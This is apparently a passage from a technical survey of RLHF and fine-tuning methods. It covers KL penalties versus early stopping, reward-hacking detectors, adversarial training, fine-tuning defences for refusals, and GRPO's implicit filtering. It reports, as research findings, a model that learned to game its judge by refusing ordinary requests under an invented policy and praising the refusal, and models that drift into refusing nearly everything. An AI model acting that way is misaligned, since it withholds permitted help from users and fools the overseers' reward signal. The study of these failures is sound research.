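*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (February 2026) contains better evidence that the two differ. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on preferences from GPT-4.1 Nano and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training. The table gives the share of test answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer. The last two methods are alternatives to the standard penalty.

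| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Training with the KL penalty beat training without it by 4 to 9 points, even though both used early stopping. If the penalty were only a stopping rule, it should have added little. However, the researchers tried between two and five penalty weights for each model size and kept the best, which favours the penalty. Results also varied widely between runs. When the researchers repeated the whole procedure three times with the middle-sized model, the penalty's win rate ranged from 25% to 39%.

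The penalty made a much larger difference when a weak language model judged answers to school math problems. A model with 1.5 billion parameters started at 37.5% accuracy and fell to 1.9% without a penalty, but reached 55.5% with one. In a similar run with a smaller model, accuracy without a penalty peaked early and then declined, so stopping early might have prevented much of this damage too. When a program checked the answers instead, the penalty didn't help the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 points.

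### Flat regions and reference resets

*Gradient regularization* replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the policy gradient. If $J$ is the average proxy reward, training maximizes

$$J - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla J \rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. This favours flat maxima, where small changes to the model's parameters barely change the reward. At a sharp maximum, two nearly identical answers can receive very different proxy scores. If their true quality is similar, the proxy must be wrong about the difference. A model that avoids sharp maxima should therefore spend its training where the proxy is more accurate.

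The paper turns this argument into a lower bound on the reward model's excess error, measured by the loss used to train it:

$$\text{excess error} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(m)\big)^2\, P$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and $m$ is the largest possible difference in true quality between two nearly identical answers. $P$ is the share of answer pairs that are nearly identical but have proxy scores more than $K$ apart. If $m$ is 0.5, $K$ is 3 and $P$ is 10%, the excess error is at least 0.022. The full argument assumes that actions vary continuously, as a robot's movements do, but a language model chooses among separate tokens. The theory also doesn't rule out a flat maximum that is wrong.

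*Reference resets* keep the KL penalty but periodically replace its starting model with the current model, typically every 200 updates. In theory, $k$ rounds with penalty weight $\beta$ lead to the same policy as a single long round with weight $\beta/k$, because each round multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ before rescaling. Resets should then be no better than a weaker penalty.

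On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, the researchers compared resets at a KL weight of 0.3 with an ordinary penalty at 0.06. After 1,200 updates, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. Resets also gave more gold reward for a given KL divergence than any fixed weight the researchers tried. Gradually lowering the weight helped, but not as much. Resets raised Pythia 1B's win rate from 62% to 78% but did not improve the largest Qwen model in this test.

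These results limit how far Gao and colleagues' finding extends, because a different training path can raise the curve even if a different penalty weight only moves a model along it.

The paper attributes the benefit of resets to flatter maxima. In each round, the gradient grew and then shrank, and as it shrank, the maximum became less sharp and the reward model's error fell. This is only a correlation, but the tests of gradient regularization provide more direct evidence. Strong regularization brought the reward model's error below its initial level, which neither the KL penalty nor resets did.

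Some of the benefit may come from incidental implementation choices. Gradient regularization compares the gradient at two nearby settings of the parameters, and in theory the second setting needs newly written answers. The researchers reused the old answers to save time, and the win rate was 58.4%, compared with 53.0% for new answers. They also left the input and output layers unchanged when moving to the second setting, and including those layers lowered the best win rate to 53.6%. The theory predicts neither difference, but each configuration was run with only one seed, so both could be noise.

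### Stopping when hacking appears

Even a gold score can fail to show when the model has reached its peak, because the model can learn to fool the gold judge. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the training judge was a smaller Qwen3 model that reasoned before scoring. Llama's gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly. The researchers read more than 100 of its answers and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented policy that forbade them, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, so waiting for the gold score to fall would not have stopped this run.

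Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for hacking in the answers themselves. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a list of numbers $s$ that keeps information relevant to human preferences and discards the rest. They then measure how far an answer lies from those the model wrote before reinforcement learning:

$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

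$\mu$ is the average of the earlier answers and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary, so a given change raises $D^2$ more in a direction where ordinary answers vary little. Suppose two independent numbers describe each answer, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. An answer 4 units from the average on the first number alone has $D^2 = 16$, and 0.03% of ordinary answers would lie that far out. The same change on the second number alone gives $D^2 = 1.8$, which 41% of ordinary answers would exceed. Miao and colleagues flag an answer when less than 1% of ordinary answers would lie as far out.

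Miao and colleagues tested this with four language models on three sets of prompts. The answers that GPT-4 identified as hacked were consistently outliers. The share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, and the researchers propose using that rise as a signal to stop.

This method still limits distance from the starting model, but changes unrelated to preferences should affect its distance measure less than they affect KL divergence. The method could also flag a new kind of good answer as hacking. It depends on InfoRM, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably indicate hacking.

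The same distance can serve as a penalty during training. In a test with a lower risk of hacking, GPT-4 preferred the penalized model's answers on 26% of helpfulness prompts and the unpenalized model's on 24%, with the rest tied. The penalty therefore helped little on those prompts, but somewhat more on prompts about harmful requests.

The size of the gradient may also warn of hacking. In the mathematics experiment with a language model judge, it increased as hacking began. The researchers caution that it could be misleading if the model settled on a flat but incorrect maximum.

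### A penalty that preserved hacking

A KL penalty can also prevent training from removing bad behaviour that the starting model already has. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) showed this with a tiny network that multiplies single digits. For each of 64 problems, a flawed checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer. At the start of training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong.

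When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training without a KL penalty reduced this share by 10 percentage points and raised accuracy to 97.8%. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the share didn't change and accuracy reached only 82.1%.

By the formula for the best penalized policy, the probabilities of the correct answer and the accepted wrong answer grow by the same factor, because the checker gives both the same reward. Suppose the starting model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, the accepted wrong answer 10% and other answers 50%. With a penalty weight of 0.3, the best policy gives them 77%, 19% and 3% of the time. Under both policies, a fifth of the rewarded answers are wrong.

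Training without the penalty could do better because all 64 problems share one network. A wrong answer that earns a reward on one problem earns nothing on the other 63, so updates from those problems make it less likely on all 64. This advantage disappears if the same wrong answer earns a reward on every problem. In that case, a larger learning rate raised the share of rewarded answers that were wrong by 60 percentage points on average, and staying close to the starting model would have been safer.

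Li and colleagues deliberately taught the network these wrong answers before reinforcement learning. Very large learning rates increased hacking even when each wrong answer worked on only one problem. It isn't clear how often the effect occurs in full-sized language models. Stopping early could also lose some of the improvement. But a run without the penalty can continue until the wrong answers become rare, while the best penalized policy always keeps the original proportions.

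### When a penalty and a stopping rule differ

A stopping rule ends training on every prompt at once, which works poorly if the model drifts faster on some prompts than on others. Suppose half the prompts drift four times as fast as the rest, and both halves follow the illustrative curve with its peak at $d = 4.48$. The best single stopping point leaves the fast half at $d = 5.9$ and the slow half at $d = 1.5$. The average gold reward is then 1.48, but it would be 1.79 if both halves were at the peak.

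A KL penalty applies to the drift on each prompt separately, so it can hold back the fast half of the prompts while the slow half catches up. But a single penalty weight won't necessarily bring every prompt to its peak, because where each prompt settles depends on the proxy's scores for it, including the errors in those scores.

The penalty can also become weakest where the model has drifted furthest. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) studies models that can decline to answer and lose points for errors. If a model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$ and started at $v_0$, the penalty's pull on $v$ is proportional to

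$$\sigma'(v)\,(v - v_0)$$

If a model starts by answering 98% of questions, so that $v_0 = 4$, the KL penalty's pull back toward that rate is 1 when the model answers half of them, 0.14 when it answers 2%, and only 0.004 when it answers 0.03%. The incentive from the reward shrinks in the same way, so the model can get stuck refusing almost everything. A rule that stopped training when the answer rate fell too low would avoid this problem, because it doesn't depend on the gradient.

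Developers who need to keep training can't stop at the peak. A penalty lets training continue, but with a fixed reward model it does not remove the limit on the model's gains. One solution is to collect new preferences and train a new reward model before the old one becomes unreliable. On the illustrative curve, one long run to $d = 8$ yields a gold reward of 1.35. Two runs that each cover a distance of 4, with a new reward model for the second, would yield 3.56 in total. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit from their curve but did not test it. The derivation assumes that each new reward model follows the same curve and that the distances add up.

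## When training stops and how large its steps are

The KL penalty often works much like early stopping. With some other methods, researchers stopped training early, treated this as a detail, and credited the result to a new algorithm. The learning rate is a similar detail in defences meant to preserve a language model's refusals.

### Training on altered images

Tiny changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. *Adversarial training* prepares the classifier by training it on altered pictures:

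$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\ell$ is the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. $\Delta$ is the set of permitted alterations, commonly those that change no pixel by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The inner maximization finds the most damaging alteration $\delta$, and the outer minimization adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered picture.

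Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), nudges every pixel several times, each time in whichever direction raises the loss. A pixel that starts at 100 must stay between 92 and 108, so if a nudge would take it to 110, PGD sets it to 108.

The stated mechanism is that training on the worst permitted alterations teaches the classifier to withstand them. Researchers measure success by *robust error*, the share of test pictures the classifier gets wrong under attack. Many papers proposed improvements on the plain method, and the best known was TRADES, which changes the objective to balance accuracy on ordinary pictures against resistance to attack.

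### Errors that rise late in training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a classifier with the plain method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, halfway through training. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end, even though the classifier kept improving on its training pictures. Rice and colleagues call this *robust overfitting*. It surprised researchers because ordinary classifiers usually improve or hold steady with more training.

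They also reran TRADES and let it train to the end.

| Method | Robust error at best checkpoint | Robust error at end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 44.1% | 50.6% |

Early stopping, an incidental component of TRADES, accounts for nearly all of its apparent advance over the plain method, from 51.4% robust error to the published 43.4%. The TRADES code ended training one pass through the data after the learning rate dropped, close to the best moment, while the original version of the plain method had no such stop. In the table, stopping at the best checkpoint lowers robust error by 8.2 points for the plain method and 6.5 for TRADES. Switching from the plain method to TRADES lowers it by 0.8 points at the end of training and raises it by 0.9 at the best checkpoint.

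Choosing a checkpoint by its test results makes its error look too low, so Rice and colleagues also chose one using 1,000 images held out from the training set. With a smaller network, that checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so very little of the gain came from using test results to choose.

The late rise appeared on every dataset tested. With further training, the robust error of two published classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, went from about 63% to 85% on one and 95% on the other. Neither lowering the learning rate more smoothly nor making the network larger prevented the rise, although larger networks had lower error overall.

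Standard remedies for overfitting could not replace early stopping. Without early stopping, penalties on large parameters and two ways of varying the training pictures gave final errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping alone. With 500,000 additional pictures, labelled by an ordinary classifier, the best checkpoint had an error of 40.2%. But the error fluctuated so much between passes that it averaged 47.1% at the end of training, so even this method needed a well-chosen stopping point.

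These results undermine the explanations for refinements to adversarial training, but not the explanation for adversarial training itself. Papers credited new objectives with gains that an earlier checkpoint of the old method could match.

### Settings that changed the ranking

The conclusion about TRADES was slightly too harsh. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) compared the training settings of 21 papers and found them highly inconsistent. One of these settings is *weight decay*, which pulls all the parameters slightly towards zero at each update. TRADES used 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for the plain method.

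Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values on the same kind of network and selected the best checkpoint each time. They tested the classifiers with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The table shows the share of pictures classified correctly under attack.

| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.7% | 52.2% |
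| TRADES | 50.9% | 53.8% |

With equal weight decay, TRADES beats the plain method by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. If each method keeps the value its users had chosen, the plain method wins by 1.3 points. The new objective therefore helps, but changing the weight decay helps more, adding about 3 points on average. TRADES retrained with the larger value also beat the best results then on the AutoAttack leaderboard.

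At the higher weight decay, TRADES classified 84.0% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 86.1% for the plain method. Part of its advantage in robustness may simply reflect a different balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

The importance of weight decay is easy to miss because it hardly affects accuracy on unaltered pictures. Across the three values common in earlier papers, the plain method's accuracy on those pictures stayed close to 86%, while its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack ranged from 49.5% to 56.6%. A smaller value made the network learn faster but overfit sooner. This timing doesn't fully explain the difference, because the largest value still did best when Pang and colleagues lowered the learning rate before overfitting began.

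Batch size, the number of examples in each update, had a similar effect. Raising it from 128 to 512 cut accuracy under the PGD attack from 56.6% to 50.2%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought accuracy back to 55.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from a learning rate that was too low for the larger batch, but an experimenter who changed only the batch size would have attributed all of it to batch size.

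One explanation for robust overfitting is that late training settles in a sharp minimum of the loss, the counterpart of the sharp maxima that gradient regularization avoids in RLHF. A classifier in a flat minimum should be more accurate on pictures that differ from its training set. Adversarial weight perturbation, a later method, flattens the minimum by training against harmful changes to the parameters as well as the pictures, and it greatly reduces the late rise in error. But changing the parameters also makes the training pictures harder to fit, which could reduce overfitting whether or not flatness matters.

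### Gentler fine-tuning

Developers often take a language model that already refuses harmful requests and fine-tune it for a particular job. This can weaken the refusals, even when the new training data is harmless. Researchers have responded with defences that add safety examples, restrict the updates or repair the model afterwards.

Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, asked how much of the damage came from poorly chosen training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, a set of about 14,000 harmless instructions and answers, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the number of passes through the data and the number of batches combined into each update. They gave the fine-tuned model harmful requests and counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as unsafe. A language model graded the quality of the fine-tuned model's answers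 to ordinary questions from 1 to 10.

| Fine-tuning method | Extra safety examples | Unsafe responses | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | No | 16.0% | 4.5 |
| Usual settings with an $\ell_2$ penalty | No | 14.4% | 3.8 |
| Tuned settings | No | 4.6% | 4.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in | Yes | 4.8% | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | Yes | 0.6% | 3.8 |
| Weight averaging | No | 2.7% | 4.3 |

Better settings removed 71% of the unsafe responses, about as many as mixing in safety examples did. A-GEM, which uses safety examples to correct updates that conflict with them, removed even more, but the model's answers to ordinary questions were worse. The pattern was similar in two smaller models. Better settings cut the share of unsafe responses from 63% to 13% for a Qwen model and from 49% to 18% for a Phi model, while A-GEM brought both below 5%. Poorly chosen settings therefore explain much of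 the damage in these tests, but special defences can still add protection.

Tuning helped less against jailbreaks. Llama's rate of unsafe responses to them fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Its score on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks also dropped, from 80% to 75%, so the tuned model may have become slightly too cautious.

The choice of data can matter more than the settings. Fine-tuning on ORCA, another set of harmless instructions, produced almost no unsafe responses with either 15,000 or 50,000 examples, so a defence tested on it would have had almost nothing to prevent.

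### How far the parameters move

Kim and colleagues explain their results by how far fine-tuning moves the model's parameters. They describe a "safety basin", a region around the original model where refusals survive. Large steps carry the model out of the basin, while smaller steps let it learn the task without leaving. As evidence, they added random noise to the parameters and found that refusals disappeared well before the model lost its general abilities. Their fine-tuned models also tended to give more unsafe responses the further they had moved.

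Weight averaging is supposed to keep the model near its starting point. It maintains a running average of the parameters:

$$\bar{\theta}_t = \eta\,\bar{\theta}_{t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

$\theta_t$ is the model after update $t$, and $\eta$ is the weight on the previous average. The stated mechanism is that the average retains some of the original model and its safety training. But the result in the table is for $\eta = 0.25$, where each update cuts the original model's share of the average to a quarter of what it was. After ten updates, about one part in a million remains. One pass through Dolly takes around 1,800 updates at the paper's batch size of 8. By this formula, the average is almost the same as the latest model.

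If training instead continued from the average each time, the formula would shorten every step by a quarter, which amounts to a slightly lower learning rate. Such a small change seems unlikely to reduce unsafe responses from 16% to 2.7%. The code may mix in the original parameters in some way that the formula leaves out. The measured protection could be real either way, but an engineer who implemented the formula as printed might not get it.

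The $\ell_2$ penalty raises another problem for the distance explanation. Such a penalty usually applies to distance from the original parameters in this kind of method, but this one barely reduced unsafe responses on Dolly and didn't reduce them on a second dataset. A stronger penalty might have worked better.

*Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested distance more directly by keeping a model close to its original parameters while training it on data that included harmful examples. Between update 60 and update 600, the distance stayed almost constant (0.90 to 0.88), while the share of harmful responses rose from 8% to 73%. In the same paper, models trained on harmless tasks moved more than twice as far. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

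The two findings are compatible. When the data is harmless, lost refusals are a side effect of training, so smaller steps should cause less damage. When the data rewards harmful answers, training directly discourages refusals, and a large network has many ways to change its behaviour with only small changes to its weights. Gentle training settings, such as small steps, are a reasonable precaution for a developer who controls the training data, but a company that lets customers supply their own data can't rely on them.

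### Restricting the direction of updates

If distance alone isn't enough, a defence could restrict the direction of change. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, subtract the parameters of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version. They call the difference the alignment direction. AsFT penalizes the part of an update $\Delta W$ that is perpendicular to it:

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\, \lVert C_{\perp}\, \Delta W \rVert^2$$

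$C_{\perp}$ removes the part of the update along the alignment direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If that direction were horizontal, an update of 3 across and 4 up would have a squared length of 25, and AsFT would penalize 16 of that.

In the main experiment, a tenth of the training data was harmful. On a news classification task, AsFT reduced harmful responses from 17.6% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy. With only clean data, the harmful response rate was 2.4% with plain fine-tuning and 1.6% with AsFT, so there was little damage to prevent.

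The stated mechanism depends on the alignment direction being unusually safe. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-2 tolerated a change 13 times larger along this direction than along a harmful one. But the harmful direction came from training on harmful data, so it should be unusually damaging. A comparison with random directions would be a better test.

AsFT's penalty may also be close to an ordinary penalty on distance. The alignment direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.008 with a random update and 0.0006 with a harmful one. If alignment is a single direction, as the paper describes it, less than 0.01% of either update's squared length lies along that direction, and AsFT would penalize the rest.

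This also weakens the evidence from the paper's ablation. When Yang and colleagues penalized only movement along the alignment direction, the rate of harmful responses stayed high, as the stated mechanism predicts. But that penalty would leave almost all of the update unrestricted, so it should fail whatever the direction represents. A more informative control would penalize distance equally in all directions, with matched strength.

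### Protection at different learning rates

Yang and colleagues also report that AsFT keeps harmful responses low over a wider range of learning rates than two defences that use safety examples. If so, AsFT would spare developers some tuning, which would be an advantage over just choosing gentle settings.

A later comparison contradicts this. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a defence called CWAC and compared it with AsFT and plain fine-tuning at learning rates from 0.0000001 to 0.001, with five training passes each time. The table gives the reported rise in harmful responses as the learning rate increased.

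| Method | Lower learning rate | Higher learning rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53% | 80% | 27 points |
| AsFT | 47% | 82% | 35 points |
| CWAC | 35% | 68% | 33 points |

AsFT lost its advantage at the higher rate. Peng and colleagues describe CWAC as much more stable, but its score rose by more than plain fine-tuning's. CWAC was safer at both ends of the range but still sensitive to the learning rate. The figures at the lower end are surprisingly high, since a model trained with extremely small steps should hardly change. The original model's score on the same requests would show how much of the 53% came from fine-tuning.

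CWAC restricts both the model's weights and its *activations*, the signals inside the network as it processes text. It limits weight updates to directions that barely affect one part of each layer when the model reads harmful requests. It also penalizes changes in selected internal features linked to refusal. The stated mechanism is that either restriction alone leaves a way round. Peng and colleagues support this with an approximation for the change in one layer's output:

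$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0 h_0) \odot \left(W_0\, \Delta h + \Delta W\, h_0\right)$$

$W_0$ and $h_0$ are the layer's original weights and input, $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$ are the changes in them, and $f'$ is the slope of the layer's activation function. Fixing the layer's weights removes the second term but leaves the first. But for a given request, the input $h$ can change only if weights elsewhere in the network change. The argument therefore shows that restricting some of the weights isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out weight restrictions altogether.

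The ablation gives better support. Each restriction reduced harmful responses by itself, and the two together gave the lowest scores on all four models at every training length tested. Both restrictions seem to contribute, although neither result shows that they block the particular routes the theory describes.

### What a fair comparison needs

Results for the same defence can differ widely between papers. On film-review classification, with Llama-2-7B and a tenth of the data harmful, Yang and colleagues reported 6% harmful responses for AsFT, while Peng and colleagues reported 40%. Plain fine-tuning also produced more harmful responses in the second paper, at 79% compared with 48%, so its test was probably harsher. The papers drew their harmful examples from different collections, and a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from the data and how much from the training settings.

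A defence that shrinks updates may work best at a high learning rate, where plain fine-tuning does the most damage. Each method, including plain fine-tuning, therefore needs its own search over learning rates, with the same number of attempts.

The stopping time needs the same treatment. Lu and colleagues found that several defences that worked early in training had harmful scores above 30% within ten passes. An evaluation with only a few passes would have missed these failures. But stopping sooner isn't always safer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on harmless data and found that harmful responses generally increased during the first two passes and then declined. Stopping after one pass to limit the damage might have left the model near its most harmful.

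Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose choosing the settings by performance on the task the model is meant to learn, as a developer normally would. They applied this rule to plain LoRA and to SafeLoRA, which adjusts the finished LoRA update towards the alignment direction, and kept the most accurate checkpoint for each method. Each cell gives accuracy on the task, followed by the share of harmful responses.

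| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, school mathematics | 46% / 5.1% | 68% / 6.9% | 68% / 3.2% |
| Llama-8B, science | 48% / 5.1% | 74% / 3.6% | 70% / 6.7% |
| Qwen-4B, school mathematics | 58% / 27.0% | 73% / 8.5% | 79% / 6.9% |
| Qwen-8B, science | 24% / 6.8% | 78% / 5.7% | 76% / 9.7% |

SafeLoRA produced fewer harmful responses than LoRA in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and task, and more in the other five. In three of the four rows above, ordinary LoRA left the model safer than it had been before fine-tuning. The comparison covers several stopping times and LoRA configurations but not different learning rates, so it meets only part of the standard.

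Measurements of safety can also be unreliable. After training on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-4B often answered harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Its measured rate of harmful responses was 49% with LoRA and 6% with SafeLoRA, but some of that difference may be due to SafeLoRA's answers being more coherent. Measured safety also depends on which requests are used. Llama-8B, fine-tuned on school mathematics, looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

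A developer also can't find the safest settings from task performance alone, because settings with similar answer quality can differ widely in safety. The developer also has to test each setting on harmful requests, using a separate set from the one in the final test. On Dolly, a new defence would then have to improve on the 4.6% unsafe responses from the tuned settings, rather than the 16% from the usual settings.

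## Filtering the training data

Besides the training settings, a method's results can depend on *filtering*, or choosing which samples a model trains on. Researchers often filter openly before training starts, but some algorithms also filter as a side effect of their formulas, which makes it easy to credit the result to another part of the algorithm.

### The filter inside GRPO

GRPO's way of scoring each answer against its group also acts as a filter. Suppose three of eight answers to a question are right, and right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages are

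$$\text{right: } \frac{1-0.375}{0.484} = +1.29 \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{0-0.375}{0.484} = -0.77$$

If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average. Every advantage is then zero, and the question drops out of the update. (Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

If the model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, the chance that all eight answers agree is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is less than 1% when $p$ is 50%, but 43% when $p$ is 10% or 90%, and 92% when $p$ is 99%. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty, and the set of these questions changes as the model improves.

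Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* whether this filter explains GRPO's advantage over Reinforce, the plain policy gradient. In their version of Reinforce, a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1. When every answer is wrong, Reinforce lowers the probability of all of them without any indication of what would be better.

Xiong and colleagues trained a small Llama model on mathematics problems with six versions of Reinforce. Dropping questions with only wrong answers raised the training reward most, while dropping questions with only right answers did little. Once both kinds were gone, normalizing by the standard deviation added little more. They conclude that GRPO's main benefit comes from discarding both kinds of question, especially those with only wrong answers, and that normalization matters much less. The table gives average accuracy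 on three sets of mathematics problems, with each method's settings tuned separately. Reinforce-Rej, their minimal baseline, adds only the filter to Reinforce.

| Method | What it learns from | Qwen, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Reinforce | All answers | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce-Rej | Questions with mixed results | 56.4% | 28.5% |
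| GRPO | Questions with mixed results, normalized scores | 56.3% | 28.4% |
| RAFT | Right answers only | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | Right answers only, with clipping | 56.1% | 27.6% |

Reinforce-Rej matches GRPO on both models, which is good evidence that the filter is enough. But one of the six versions doesn't fit this explanation. It only subtracts the average reward from each score, which has the same effect as the filter because it sets every score in a uniform group to zero, yet it did not raise the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation may matter more in combination with this subtraction than Xiong and colleagues suggest. The result could also be noise, since the ablation covers one model and appears only as graphs.

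### Rejection sampling as a substitute

RAFT in the table is a form of rejection sampling. The model writes several answers to each question, a program keeps the correct ones, and the model fine-tunes on those. Questions with only wrong answers drop out automatically because they provide no correct answers to train on. RAFT++ adds clipping and a correction for answers from a slightly older version of the model, and it scored within a point of GRPO on both models.

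*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, October 2026) found a much larger gap. Chaudhry trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on artificial counting problems, such as taking the even numbers in a range, squaring them and finding the median. GRPO and rejection sampling used the same problems and the same checking program. For rejection sampling, Chaudhry used the best of nine settings on each set of problems, but GRPO had only one setting. On a mixture of 100 easy, medium and hard problems, GRPO raised test accuracy from 67.3% to 78.8%, and rejection sampling raised it to 69.6%.

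Chaudhry then applied GRPO's filter explicitly by keeping only the 73 problems that the original model had solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. If the filter explained GRPO's advantage, training on this set should have improved rejection sampling. Instead, rejection sampling's accuracy was 2.7 points lower than with the full mixture, a difference close to the variation from repeating an evaluation on a different machine. GRPO's accuracy was about the same with both sets, as expected if it was already filtering. The share of groups that gave GRPO nothing to learn from rose from under 30% at the start of training to over 60% at the end.

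Curation may have been a poor filter for rejection sampling, though. It excluded 20 hard problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts. With 192 attempts per problem, rejection sampling had found correct answers to at least 15 of the 20. Curation discarded those rare successes, and GRPO made most of its gains on hard problems.

The two studies also collected their data differently. RAFT collects new answers from the current model throughout training, and Xiong and colleagues drew their questions from a pool of about 860,000. Chaudhry's main version of rejection sampling collected answers once, from the original model, and trained on them for several passes. A three-round version, which used answers from the latest model in the second and third rounds, narrowed the 10.9-point gap between the methods on the curated set by 3.2 points. Chaudhry therefore doesn't claim to contradict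 the earlier result. A filter may work well when the answers come from the current model but poorly when they come from an earlier one.

### What wrong answers add

Rejection sampling discards wrong answers, which can show that a step in a right answer is a mistake. Suppose a faulty step appears in one of the three right answers in the earlier example and in four of the five wrong ones. Rejection sampling copies the step along with the rest of the right answer. Under GRPO, the advantages of the answers that contain it add up to about −1.8, so the step becomes less likely. In general, if $n$ of $G$ answers are right, and the step appears in $k^+$ right answers and $k^-$ wrong ones, GRPO's push is proportional to

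$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

This is the share of right answers that contain the step minus the share of wrong answers that do.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses this argument to explain an experiment with an artificial language in which a program can check every step. Rejection sampling improved faster at first and then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving. Both methods found shortcuts, but most of those that rejection sampling learned were invalid steps that had happened to appear in successful answers.

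Flawed steps in right answers are also common in ordinary mathematics. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to examine 2,000 answers from a Qwen model and found flawed reasoning in 26% of the right ones. The paper's filter uses a second model to score each step, then discards the lower-scoring half of the right answers. This removed 66% of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed 50%, so the filter helps only moderately. About 18% of the answers it keeps still contain flawed reasoning.

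Wrong answers may also keep a model's output varied. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed down as its answers became more alike. Raising the upper clipping bound from 1.2 to 1.28 kept the answers more varied and improved later results, so changing the clipping can partly replace the wrong answers.

A positive-only filter also underperformed for agents that carry out tasks on websites. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads screenshots and operates a browser. It completed 39.3% of test tasks with RAFT++ and 45.4% with a modified GRPO. Bai and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to RAFT++ not pushing the model away from failures, but they acknowledge that no ablation isolates this effect. Each figure also comes from a single run. An earlier system that learned only from its successes reached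 42.9%, so other parts of the setup may account for much of the gap.

These experiments all measure correct answers and completed tasks rather than safety. A filter could improve both without preventing any harm.

### Copying only the safe runs

*Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy from recordings of earlier behaviour, without new trial and error, which makes it attractive for machines whose mistakes are dangerous. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) assembled recordings for 38 simulated robot and driving tasks and compared specialized safety methods with *behaviour cloning*, which imitates the recorded actions.

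BC-All imitates every recording, while BC-Safe imitates only those whose total cost stayed within the limit. The two differ only in this filter, so BC-Safe is a minimal baseline for the field. The specialized methods use the cost in other ways. CDT is a sequence model that takes a target cost and a target reward as inputs. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ estimate the long-run cost of each action, and COptiDICE reweights the recordings.

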